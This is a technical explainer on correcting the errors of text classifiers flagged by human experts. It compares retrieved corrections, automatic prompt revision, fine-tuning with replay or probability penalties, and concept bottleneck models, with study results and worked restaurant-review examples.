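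Each new advert goes through two searches. The first looks for similar adverts that the model got wrong. If it finds a close match, the prompt instructs the model to address that possible mistake before choosing a label. The second runs after the model answers and compares the model's reasoning with the flawed reasoning in the store. If there is a match, a further prompt instructs the model to check its answer for the same flaw.

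The first search clearly reduced repeated mistakes and raised precision. The second seemed to make the classifier worse, because the model changed correct answers when challenged, much as GPT-3.5 did on CommonSenseQA. The three-page report describes an early trial and gives no figures. The reviewers checked every advert that the model accepted but only 5 to 10 percent of those it rejected, so the store probably contains mostly wrongly accepted adverts. Warnings about those would raise precision even if they also made the model reject some suitable jobs.

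On the restaurant site, the stored correction for the Phoenix review would say that mentioning hip hop is not praise for the noise level. The system should retrieve this correction for the next review that mentions a playlist. But vectors capture the general meaning of a text, and most of the Phoenix review is about friendly staff, coffee and beer, so the search may well retrieve the correction for a review of another friendly bar that never mentions music, but miss it for a complaint about slow service that mentions a playlist in passing. Storing both the relevant sentence and the whole review with the correction would probably help.

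A retrieved correction can also be relevant to a case but wrong for it. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), a memory for AI agents, stores a correction only after a test has confirmed that it works, along with the conditions for using it. If an agent searches for people aged "at least 18" with the filter "over 18", the memory records the fix and the requirement to include the boundary value. The agent shouldn't apply that fix to a later search for people strictly above 18, and a separate selector can skip all stored corrections. The Phoenix correction needs a similar condition, so that it doesn't apply when the reviewer praises the music.

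Stored corrections can contradict each other, just as rules can. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), the model overwrites old notes when newer feedback contradicts them. This makes sense when one user has changed their mind, but if two experts disagree about music, it keeps only the later expert's correction.

### Revising the prompt automatically

Writing rules by hand takes time, and a language model can draft them from the errors. Cui and colleagues' method, ERGO, works like this:

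1. A program runs the classifier on 20 labelled training texts. The first prompt is a single sentence that lists the labels.
2. The program sorts the answers into right and wrong.
3. A language model reads both groups, works out which labels the classifier confuses and why, writes rules to separate them, and rewrites the whole prompt, including any examples.
4. The program scores the new prompt on a separate validation set, usually of about 100 texts.
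5. The cycle repeats with the next 20 texts. At the end, the program keeps the prompt with the best validation score and discards the others.

The right answers in step 3 matter because a model given only errors tends to write overly broad rules that break cases that already worked. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) adds a stage before rewriting the prompt. It runs each case several times, because a model can fail in different ways on the same case, and sorts the failures into types.

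Cui and colleagues compared ERGO with two established tools. DSPy searches through combinations of instructions and examples, and GEPA repeatedly alters the instructions in response to errors and keeps the versions that do well. These are test accuracies in percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset (number of labels) | 20 random examples | DSPy | GEPA | ERGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
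| TREC (6) | 87.8 | 84.6 | 85.3 | 90.0 |
| CLINC150 (150) | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 94.4 |
| RTE (2) | 91.8 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.2 |
| Ethos (2) | 85.6 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 88.1 |
| Yahoo Answers (10) | 73.3 | 73.9 | 72.9 | 71.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups (20) | 69.9 | 69.2 | 68.7 | 66.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (2) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.8 |
| MASSIVE (60) | 90.1 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 87.8 |
| Average | 85.6 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.6 |

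On average, none of the three tools did noticeably better than 20 random examples. ERGO did best where a rule could express the distinction behind the errors, as on TREC, and worst where the errors were scattered across many overlapping topics, as on 20 Newsgroups. A rule is therefore worth trying if the same cause keeps appearing in the expert's error records, but ordinary examples are probably the better choice if the causes are all different.

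Results on other kinds of tasks are no more encouraging. *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six automatic methods for revising prompts on Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly on tasks such as summarising and judging answers. In 49 percent of 72 runs, the revised prompt did worse than the plain one. All six methods helped on one task, which required a structured output format that the model could produce but didn't use by default.

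They suggest a small check before starting, in which you write 10 to 20 candidate prompts, try them on 20 held-out questions, and give up if the best one gains less than 2 points. A classifier needs to be checked on more than 20 examples, because getting one more review right out of 20 already adds 5 points, and the best of 20 prompts will often gain that much by luck.

### Prompts that fit only the cases they came from

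Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counted how many answers automatic revision fixed and how many it broke. One of their tasks was to decide whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay under US law. GPT-5 revised the prompt using 50 labelled cases, half of them for validation, and two smaller models then used it on 49 test cases:

| | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
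| Validation accuracy | 76% → 96% | 68% → 80% |
| Test accuracy | 71.4% → 73.5% | 71.4% → 69.4% |
| Correction rate | 7 of 14 (50%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Disruption rate | 6 of 35 (17%) | 9 of 35 (26%) |

Accuracy rose sharply on the validation cases but barely changed on the test cases, partly because GPT-5 saw the validation cases while revising the prompt. In a separate check, the researchers included the test cases in the feedback too, and accuracy was 95.3 percent, compared with 73.4 percent when they left them out. Some of the newly right and newly wrong answers are also noise, since these models sometimes change their answers when the prompt stays the same.

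Mitra and Mahmud's tool builds on every revision, even a bad one, and chooses the best only at the end. In one round, validation accuracy on the hearsay task dropped from 68 to 44 percent before it recovered. Mitra and Mahmud also showed GPT-5 which answers its last edit had fixed and broken. Its next edits changed fewer answers, 3.1 per round instead of 5.2, but test accuracy fell by more than 5 points with or without this information.

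Small validation sets make it hard to choose between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), where the task was to decide whether evidence supports a claim, two prompts each got 16 of 24 development cases right, but their accuracy differed by 8 points on 120 held-out cases. An accuracy measured on 24 cases has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so this difference is unsurprising. The results also suggest a limit to what prompting can fix, since 49 of the 120 cases stayed wrong under the original prompt and all seven alternatives.

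A revised prompt can also improve the score by reducing one kind of error while increasing another. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of whether language models can spot false citations, used GEPA to revise a prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5. On 831 held-out citations, balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on false and genuine citations, rose from 0.70 to 0.76. The share of genuine citations that the model wrongly flagged fell from 47 to 22 percent, but the share of false citations that it caught also fell, from 87 to 75 percent. If missing a false citation is the more serious mistake, the old prompt may be better. Similarly, before a clinic accepts a prompt that sends fewer routine messages to the doctor, it should check whether the prompt also misses more urgent ones.

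### When the model changes

A prompt correction works with a particular model, which the company that runs it may replace. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested four prompts for detecting toxic comments on five versions of GPT-3.5. Moving to a newer version lowered accuracy in 59 percent of their comparisons, and 10.9 percent of individual predictions went from right to wrong. On one dataset, a detailed definition of toxicity was the best prompt for four versions in a row, but with the fifth, a short instruction with two examples beat it by 8.7 points.

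Those models are also old, but Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in 2026. On the task where all six methods helped Claude Haiku, only one of them helped Amazon's Nova Lite. Cui and colleagues' rules transferred better between models. The smaller Haiku averaged 82.9 percent accuracy with prompts that Claude Sonnet had refined, and 82.4 percent with prompts refined on Haiku itself. This may be because a rule about how TREC labels companies describes the dataset, so it is useful to any model that can follow it. But both models come from the same company, so this is a fairly weak test of transfer.

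The expert should therefore record which model version each prompt was written for, and rerun the labelled cases whenever the version changes, including those the model used to classify correctly.

### What a longer prompt costs

The model has to process the correction again with every text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. Twenty examples of 150 tokens each add 3,000 tokens to every classification, or 3 billion over a million classifications. The last column assumes a price of $1 per million input tokens, chosen only to make the sums easy:

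| Added to the prompt | Tokens per review | Tokens per million reviews | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule of 40 tokens | 40 | 40 million | $40 |
| Two retrieved corrections of 150 tokens | 300 | 300 million | $300 |
| Twenty examples of 150 tokens | 3,000 | 3 billion | $3,000 |

These figures exclude the caching discount that many providers give when prompts begin with the same text. Fixed rules and examples can benefit from it if they come before the review. Retrieved corrections mostly can't, because they change with each review, so the real gap between the last two rows may be much smaller. For a site with only 10,000 reviews, twenty examples would cost $30 at this price, so the expert can ignore the length of the prompt.

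Automatic revision itself can be very cheap (Mitra and Mahmud's hearsay runs cost 22 and 37 cents), but it tends to produce long prompts. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) cites a comparison by Singhal and colleagues in which some revised prompts were up to 14.7 times as long as the originals. At that rate, a 100-token instruction grows to 1,470 tokens, about as long as ten examples. The revised hearsay prompt also replaced a one-sentence task description with a six-step procedure and told the model to explain its steps before answering. The model then writes a short explanation for every case instead of one word, which adds to the cost because providers usually charge several times more for output tokens than for input tokens.

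## Fine-tuning on the flagged cases

A prompt correction adds tokens to every classification, and it doesn't work on a fine-tuned encoder such as BERT, which takes no instructions. Fine-tuning puts the correction into the model's weights, so classifying later texts takes no more compute than before. But every text passes through the same weights, so training the model to give the Phoenix review 4 stars can also change its rating of a review it already got right.

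### The training procedure

Training uses the design set. In the audit example, that is about 900 low-confidence reviews, including about 180 whose wrong ratings the experts have corrected. The developer might train on two thirds of these and keep the rest as development data.

The usual loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is cross-entropy. For $n$ flagged cases it is

$$L_{\text{flagged}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

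where $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the correct label $y_i$ of text $x_i$. If the model gives the Phoenix review a 10 percent chance of 4 stars, the loss on that review is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$. If training raises the probability to 60 percent, the loss falls to 0.51. At each step, the training program works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little that way. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

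The developer also chooses which weights to train. Training all of them gives the model the most freedom to change. Training only the last layer leaves the vector z unchanged and adjusts the weights that turn z into scores. With five labels, these are about 3,800 of BERT's 110 million weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) allows an intermediate amount of change. It freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to $W$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million.

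Training fewer weights can do more damage than training all of them. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) corrected a series of errors in FLAN-T5, a language model from Google. Its score on tasks it had learned earlier then fell by 5.5 percent with LoRA and by 3.3 percent when they trained all the weights. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), however, training all the weights did worse on news articles than a version of LoRA. One model trained on all its weights answered "There are no factual errors" to most test cases. A developer with few flagged cases should probably try both methods and compare them on the development data.

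Correcting many errors calls for a lower learning rate than correcting one. Jin and Ren used a rate of 0.0001 to correct a single error in FLAN-T5 and 0.00001 to correct a series of errors.

Training should stop before the model memorises the flagged cases. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) reports that too many steps on a small dataset can quickly make a model worse. The developer can save a copy of the model after each pass through the data and keep the one that does best on the development cases. Plain accuracy is misleading because the classifier gets 20 percent of the low-confidence reviews wrong, compared with 5 percent of reviews on the whole site. It's better to measure the correction rate and the disruption rate separately and combine them using the site's real error rate. The development data should also include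 some ordinary reviews, since low-confidence answers flip more easily than most.

### What an update breaks

Suppose a classifier is right on 9,000 of 10,000 held-out cases, and fine-tuning corrects 300 of its 1,000 errors. Whether the update helps depends on how many of the 9,000 it breaks:

| Disruption rate | Cases broken | Net change | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | +120 | 91.2% |
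| 3.3% | 300 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 4% | 360 | −60 | 89.4% |

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a prediction that goes from right to wrong a negative flip. Its negative flip rate is the number of these flips divided by all 10,000 cases, which gives 1.8 percent in the top row rather than 2. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found negative flips across a range of text classification tasks. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that language model updates with smaller overall gains had more negative flips.

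Catastrophic forgetting usually means a broader loss than negative flips, such as when a model learns to classify legal documents and can no longer do arithmetic. Negative flips also occur in a model that still does its old task well. In the middle row of the table, accuracy stays at 90 percent, but 300 users who used to get the right label now get a wrong one.

Correcting one error by fine-tuning can cause new errors on seemingly unrelated cases. Jin and Ren trained FLAN-T5 to correct its answer to a multiple-choice question about research methods in public relations. Afterward, the model wrongly labeled "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" as "not duplicates", though it had labeled them correctly before.

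The model's internal scores show how this happened. On the public relations question, training sharply lowered the scores for "not" and "duplicates". The answer there didn't change, because neither word had been close to the top score. But part of the drop carried over to the question about losing weight, where "duplicates" had led "not" by only 0.07. There, "duplicates" fell by 0.40 and "not" by 0.26, which left "not" with the higher score.

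When only the last layer is trained, the spillover has a simple formula. One training step on a text $x$ with correct label $y$ changes the score of label $k$ on any other text $x'$ by

$$\Delta s_k(x') = \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[k=y] - p_k(x)\big)\; z \cdot z'$$

In this formula, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, $p_k(x)$ is the probability the model gave label $k$ on the corrected text before the step, and $z \cdot z'$ measures how closely the two texts' vectors align. The formula omits the constant that most last layers add to each score. If the model gave the Phoenix review a 90 percent chance of 5 stars and a 10 percent chance of 4, the step raises the 4-star score and lowers the 5-star score of every review with a similar vector. The model may then give a glowing review of another friendly bar 4 stars instead of 5, even if that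 review never mentions music.

### Why errors alone are bad training data

Flagged cases are a skewed sample for training, just as they are for a prompt. If most of them are 4-star reviews that the model rated 5, the model can reduce its loss by rating every review lower. Some may also have wrong labels. Nahum and colleagues found wrong labels in nearly half of the apparent errors they checked, so fine-tuning on flagged cases that no expert has checked would teach the model many mistakes.

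In the course notes *Interventions* (2022), Wong writes that a good fix should correct the case in question, correct similar cases and leave distant cases alone. Fine-tuning on corrected cases tends to overfit, so it often achieves only the first of these.

Fine-tuning on one error at a time can undo earlier corrections. When Jin and Ren did this, each method answered more than 95 percent of the corrected cases properly immediately after training, but by the end of the series FLAN-T5 answered only 67 to 85 percent of them correctly. Collecting flagged cases and training on them together is safer.

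### Replay

The most common remedy is replay, which mixes earlier training cases in with the flagged ones:

$$L = L_{\text{flagged}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{replay}}$$

$L_{\text{replay}}$ is the same cross-entropy, averaged over the earlier cases, and $\lambda$ sets their weight. If $\lambda$ is zero, the model trains only on the errors, and if $\lambda$ is very large, the model hardly learns the corrections.

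Malon, Li and Kruus (2022), in *Fast Few-shot Debugging for NLU Test Suites*, compared replay with several alternatives. Their BERT classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, and it failed almost completely on sentence pairs with certain grammatical constructions. For each construction, they fine-tuned on ten of these pairs and tested on the other 990. They tried the following:

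- training on the ten cases alone until the model got them all right
- doing the same with a limit on how far the weights could move
- adding a penalty when the model's probabilities on randomly drawn training cases moved away from the old model's
- training on the ten alone, finding 20 training cases that this broke, then starting again from the old weights with all 30
- retraining on the whole original training set plus the ten cases

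These are averages over five constructions, with timings from one of them:

| Method | Accuracy on the construction | Accuracy on the original test set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.3% | 83.8% | |
| Ten flagged cases alone | 98.6% | 81.2% | 11 seconds |
| With a limit on weight changes | 98.6% | 81.6% | 15 seconds |
| With a penalty on changed probabilities | 100% | 82.3% | 15 seconds |
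| With 20 newly broken cases | 97.2% | 83.7% | 25 seconds |
| Full retraining, ten cases mixed in | 40.3% | 83.5% | 3.5 hours |
| Full retraining, ten cases repeated to fill half of each batch | 95.6% | 83.6% | about 7 hours |

Replaying 20 newly broken cases recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Each replayed case had the same weight as a flagged one, which corresponds to $\lambda = 2$. Mixing the ten flagged cases into the full training set worked badly because they were outnumbered by hundreds of thousands of others.

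These errors were easy to correct because Malon and colleagues took them from sets that a program had built from templates. One set of sentiment errors was harder. Training on ten cases alone left accuracy on that set at about 60 percent, slightly below where it started. Adding cases that the classifier had newly begun to get wrong raised it to 78 percent but lowered accuracy on the original test set from 92.5 to 88.5 percent.

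Choosing which cases to replay makes a large difference. Jin and Ren trained a small model to predict which earlier cases a correction would break, and replayed those. The table gives the percentage by which the score on earlier tasks fell after a series of corrections (BART0 is another language model, and 3B is a larger FLAN-T5):

| | BART0, all weights | FLAN-T5, LoRA | FLAN-T5, all weights | FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA |
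|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 9.3 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Random earlier cases | 5.8 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Cases predicted to break | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The model still learned the corrections with replay. The share of errors that stayed corrected was the same or higher in every column.

*An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find the vulnerable cases with less computation. The method sorts the earlier cases into groups, for example by label, genre and how hard the old model found them. During training, it counts how often replayed cases from each group turn out to be broken, and draws more from the groups where this happens most. The counting adds almost no computation because the model has to process the replayed cases anyway. In three experiments, including one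 on text classification, this balanced old and new accuracy better than random replay did for the same amount of computation. Methods that used extra computation to choose cases did no better than random replay. On the restaurant site, the groups could be star ratings, and the counts would soon show whether the correction is making the model rate five-star restaurants too low.

Even a little replay can help. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a model that lost an extra 13.1 points on reasoning problems after further training. When old material made up 6.25 percent of each batch, the extra loss was only 1.1 points. In *InstructReplay* (2026), standard fine-tuning on new facts lowered language models' average scores by at least 28 points on every test that required a written answer. With one replayed text for each new one and $\lambda = 0.25$, average scores fell by no more than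 3 points on any general test. Replay can also help with the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that replay had the same effect as having 1.09 to 1.87 times as much new training data, depending on the subject. None of these three experiments was about correcting a classifier's errors, and the best proportion of replayed material for that may be quite different.

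Sometimes the original training data are unavailable, usually because another company trained the model. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) shows that a language model can generate its own replay texts, and that these work well in place of the real ones. A classifier can't write reviews, but the developer can run the old version on unlabelled reviews and train the new version to reproduce its probabilities. This also teaches the new version the old version's undiscovered errors. If the aim is to change how the model treats reviews that mention music, it makes sense to leave those reviews out.

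### Staying close to the old model

Another approach is to restrict the change in the model itself. In Malon and colleagues' comparison, limiting how far the weights could move barely helped, probably because a small change in the weights can still make a large difference to some predictions. Penalising changes in the model's probabilities helped more:

$$L = L_{\text{flagged}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{k} p_{\text{old}}(k \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}(k \mid x)}{p_{\text{new}}(k \mid x)}$$

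The first sum runs over earlier training texts and the second over labels. The penalty, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the old and new models give the same probabilities. They set $\lambda$ to 10.

A developer can also average the weights of the two models. Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Forget About It*, do this several times during training. Each time, they replace the current weights $\theta$ with $\beta\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\theta$ and then continue training from there. A larger $\beta$ preserves more of the old model. They trained Qwen3, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, on four text classification tasks in a row, and then measured its average accuracy on all four:

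| Method | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 78.4% | 118 seconds |
| 10% replay | 78.8% | 133 seconds |
| Both | 79.8% | 131 seconds |

With LoRA on a 14-billion-weight version, averaging reached 79.9 percent and replay 78.6, though replay could do better on smaller models. Averaging is therefore worth trying if the old training data are missing. Part of its advantage over plain fine-tuning may come from compensating for too high a learning rate, since Kleiman and colleagues found a smaller benefit when plain fine-tuning used a lower rate.

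Using the fine-tuned model only where the old one is unsure can still add errors, because many of the old model's uncertain predictions may be right. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a similar arrangement for sentiment analysis, with a separately trained encoder as the second model. Of the 216 predictions the first model was least confident about, 90 were wrong. The second model corrected 24 of these but broke 59 of the 126 right ones. A fine-tuned copy of the first model would probably differ from it less and break fewer.

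### Giving errors more weight in a full retraining

If there is time for a full retraining, the developer can give the errors more weight. Just Train Twice (Liu et al., 2021) trains a first model briefly, then trains a second model with extra weight on the training cases the first got wrong. The idea is that these errors are mostly cases where a shortcut fails, such as a harmless comment that mentions a religion when most comments in the training data that mention it are toxic.

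Mislabelled cases undermine this method. Suppose a training set of 10,000 texts has 300 wrong labels, and the first model also misclassifies 500 texts whose labels are right. If the model gives the true label for nearly all the mislabelled texts, these will count as errors too, and more than a third of the cases with extra weight will have the wrong label. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to all methods that look for cases with a high loss, and proposes giving more weight to training cases that resemble a small, carefully labelled validation set. On the restaurant site, an expert who has checked the flagged cases has already removed much of this problem.

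A faster method retrains only the last layer, using cases that the model has not seen. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why this helps with shortcuts, using two image datasets and two text datasets. The text classifiers were BERT models that detected toxic comments and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Retraining the last layer helped a lot when the groups were better balanced in the new cases than in the original training data, but did not help when the mix was the same. One variant weights each case in proportion to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct label. With $\gamma = 4$, a case where the model gave the correct label 10 percent counts about 25 times as much as one where it gave 90 percent. The researchers attribute this variant's success mainly to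 the way it happens to balance the groups.

For the Phoenix error, the developer would therefore collect roughly equal numbers of reviews that praise the music and reviews that merely mention it. This can only work if the vector z already distinguishes between the two; otherwise, the developer has to train more of the model. Wong gives the example of a classifier that guesses age from photos and has learned to associate women with youth. Fine-tuning it on a small balanced set left some of the bias in place, and freezing the earlier layers left more.

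### Generating cases like the flagged ones

If ten flagged reviews about music are too few, a language model can write more. *Learning from Generalization Patterns* (2025) describes a system that collects a small model's errors on its training set, has a larger model write variants of them, and checks the quality of these variants before the next round of training. In *AutoGeTS*, Xue, Jin and colleagues (2025) searched for the examples whose imitations most improve a text classifier, and found that combining several search strategies worked better than using any one of them. Generated cases can still worsen performance on some labels. In *MisSynth* (2025), fine-tuning on generated examples of bad scientific arguments raised the overall F1 score for naming the fallacy, but lowered the score for false equivalence from 0.614 to 0.479.

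An expert should check at least a sample of the generated labels. If the language model also treats a mention of hip hop as praise, training on a thousand generated reviews will reinforce the error. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, found that BERT classifiers trained on labels from language models were less accurate than those trained on human labels, and that their results varied more between training runs. Removing uncertain labels helped only partly.

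### An example from proofreading

Masanti, Witschel and Riesen, from the University of Bern and the Swiss university FHNW, carried out the whole process, from reading errors to retraining, in *Enhancing language models with boosting and targeted fine-tuning for real-word error detection* (February 2026). A real-word error is a correctly spelled word that is wrong in its sentence. In German, for instance, "Morgen" means morning and "morgen" means tomorrow, so wrong capitalisation can change the meaning. Their classifiers predict whether a sentence contains an error in grammatical case, verb form or capitalisation.

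A Swiss proofreading agency had too few real examples for training, so the researchers took pairs of wrong and corrected words from its proofreaders' work and put the wrong words into sentences from Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned three models over several rounds. After each round, they noted which wrong words the model had missed on validation data and added up to 500 new sentences for each missed word, half of them correct. For comparison, they trained models with the same number of randomly chosen extra sentences. When a model handled only one type of error, choosing sentences by the model's errors raised accuracy by 1 to 5 points more than random choice. When one model handled all three types, random choice did as well or slightly better.

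Next, they tested mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, on the agency's real texts, and read 50 missed errors of each type. They sorted these into patterns and picked ten patterns that a program could imitate reliably, which covered 83 of the 150 errors. One of them was a wrong capital letter after a colon. They generated 30,000 more sentences for case errors and 6,000 each for the other two types, and fine-tuned mBERT again. These are the results on real texts that they had not used in the error analysis:

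| Type of error | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Case | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.85 → 0.80 |
| Verb | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.90 → 0.89 |
| Capitalisation | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.71 |
| All three together | 0.63 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.70 |

The bottom row implies that for every 1,000 sentences with an error, the model caught 770 instead of 630, but its false alarms rose from about 170 to 330. The correction itself caused some of these, because the model began to flag capital letters after colons even where they were right. Masanti and colleagues chose the number of added sentences to maximise recall while keeping precision at 70 percent or more, because a proofreader can dismiss a false alarm quickly but may never notice a missed error. In everyday use, most sentences are correct, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the model's warnings than they did in this test. This part of the study also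 didn't test randomly chosen extra sentences for comparison, so it is hard to know how much the error analysis contributed.

They also compared fine-tuning with prompting. Their best fine-tuned model, a version of Llama 3, was 94 to 96 percent accurate on the three types of error. GPT-4o was 79 to 85 percent accurate with the best of three prompts, which included examples and step-by-step instructions. About 40 percent of GPT-4o's false alarms came from invented grammar rules, inconsistent reasoning or matters of style, and one of its corrections was identical to the original phrase. The comparison favours the fine-tuned model because the test sentences came from the same error-inserting program as its training data. The comparison also used Llama 3 before any targeted fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether flagged cases are better corrected through weights or through prompts. GPT-4o is also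 an old model now.

### How many flagged cases are enough

No study here gives a general minimum number of flagged cases, but Malon and colleagues tested 5, 10 and 20 for one grammatical construction, repeating each test with eight different samples. Five were too few to correct the classifier's errors reliably. Fine-tuning on 10 or 20, plus twice as many newly broken cases, corrected the errors well and reduced accuracy elsewhere only slightly. Without the newly broken cases, increasing the number of flagged cases to 20 lowered accuracy on the original test set.

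Ten is probably close to the minimum, since template sentences vary much less than real reviews. Masanti and colleagues read 50 errors per type, but each type covered up to 13 patterns, and they generated thousands of sentences from what they learned. The number of cases per cause therefore matters more than the total. If the restaurant site has 180 flagged errors for design and 60 of them come from misreading remarks about music, fine-tuning has a reasonable chance of correcting that problem. If the 180 errors have 90 causes, the classifier will mostly memorise them.

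To find out whether more flagged cases would help, the developer can train on a quarter, half and all of the existing ones, measuring the correction and disruption rates on development data each time. If the correction rate is still rising when all the cases are used, more should help. If it has levelled off while the disruption rate keeps rising, it is better for the experts to spend their time choosing cases to replay.

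## Correcting the concepts behind a prediction

Fine-tuning needs perhaps ten flagged cases with the same cause, and the restaurant site may have only one. If its classifier is an encoder, there is no prompt to change either. But the error record for the Phoenix review includes the concept that the model got wrong, noise, as well as the right rating. In a concept bottleneck model, the expert who flagged the review can correct the value for noise and have the model recompute the rating.

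### From the review to the concepts to the rating

A concept bottleneck model for text starts with an ordinary encoder and its vector z. A concept layer then converts z into one number per concept, its activation:

$$a_j = \sigma(u_j \cdot z + b_j)$$

Here $u_j$ holds the weights for concept $j$, $b_j$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An activation near 1 stands for a positive opinion, one near 0 for a negative opinion, and one in between for no opinion. The label layer computes a score for each label $k$ from the activations alone:

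$$s_k = \sum_j W_{kj}\,a_j + v_k$$

With BERT and the four CEBaB concepts, the concept layer has about 3,000 weights and the label layer has 20, plus a few constants. An expert can read all 20 label-layer weights. Because the label layer receives only the concept activations, a wrong rating must come from a wrong activation, from those 20 weights, or from something in the review that the four concepts don't cover.

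Researchers built image classifiers with this design in 2009, before it had its current name. Neural networks trained to predict labels directly from images soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea by adding concepts to modern networks, and compared three ways of training them. All three need examples with human labels for both the concepts and the final answer.

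- In independent training, the concept part learns to predict the human concept labels, and the label layer separately learns to get from the human concept labels to the final label.
- In sequential training, the concept part learns first and then stays fixed, and the label layer learns from its predicted activations.
- In joint training, all the weights change together to reduce a single loss:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \gamma \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j}$$

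The number $\gamma$ sets how much weight training gives to predicting the concepts correctly. At zero, the model is an ordinary classifier, and its "concepts" need not match the ones people defined. At very large values, the final label has almost no effect on how the concept part is trained, much as in sequential training.

Koh and colleagues tested the schemes on images. One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 features such as wing colour. The X-ray column gives the root mean square error, roughly the typical size of a miss in grades:

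| Training | Knee X-rays (error in grades) | Birds (share wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

For text, joint training seems to be the best choice if nobody will correct the concepts. Tan and colleagues (2023) found that it predicted both ratings and concepts better than the other two schemes. They think this is because the encoder can keep adapting to both tasks at once. They tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 1, and 0.5 worked best.

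### What happened when the concepts were corrected

Koh and colleagues then replaced predicted concepts in the X-ray model with the values that radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. They corrected the concepts in a fixed order, which they had chosen using separate validation images.

This is a favourable case for the method because radiologists use these same findings to decide the grade, so someone who supplies the correct findings gives much of the answer. Diners follow no such procedure when they decide how many stars to give based on their opinion of the noise.

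The training method also affected how much corrections helped. With all ten concepts corrected, the independently trained model was the most accurate, although it had been slightly worse than the others without corrections. Its label layer had learned from human concept labels, which are what a correction supplies, whereas the other label layers had learned from predicted activations. In one jointly trained model, Koh and colleagues cut the weight on the concepts from 1 to 0.01. Giving that model the true concept values slightly increased its error.

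They also found that corrections helped less when the label layer was linear, as in the formula above, than when it was a small neural network. They could not explain why. The finding is awkward because the linear layer is the version an expert can read.

### Correcting the Phoenix review

Tan and colleagues adapted the procedure to text. The expert judges a concept to be "positive", "negative" or "unknown", but the label layer needs a number. The adapted procedure therefore replaces the concept's activation with a typical value from the training data: the 5th percentile of that concept's activations for negative, the 50th for unknown and the 95th for positive.

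Suppose the restaurant site's model adds up a single score and gives five stars to anything above 4.0 and four stars to anything between 3.0 and 4.0. (A real label layer computes five scores and picks the highest, but the arithmetic is the same.) With invented weights, the Phoenix review might look like this:

| Concept | Weight | Activation before | Contribution before | Activation after | Contribution after |
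|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| Service | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Ambiance | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Noise | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Total | | | 4.13 | | 3.65 |

The score of 4.13 gives five stars. When the expert marks noise as unknown, the program replaces its activation with the median from the training data, here 0.5. The score falls to 3.65, which gives four stars, with nothing else in the model changed. The invented weight for noise is probably too high, since food and ambiance counted for more than noise in Tan and colleagues' model.

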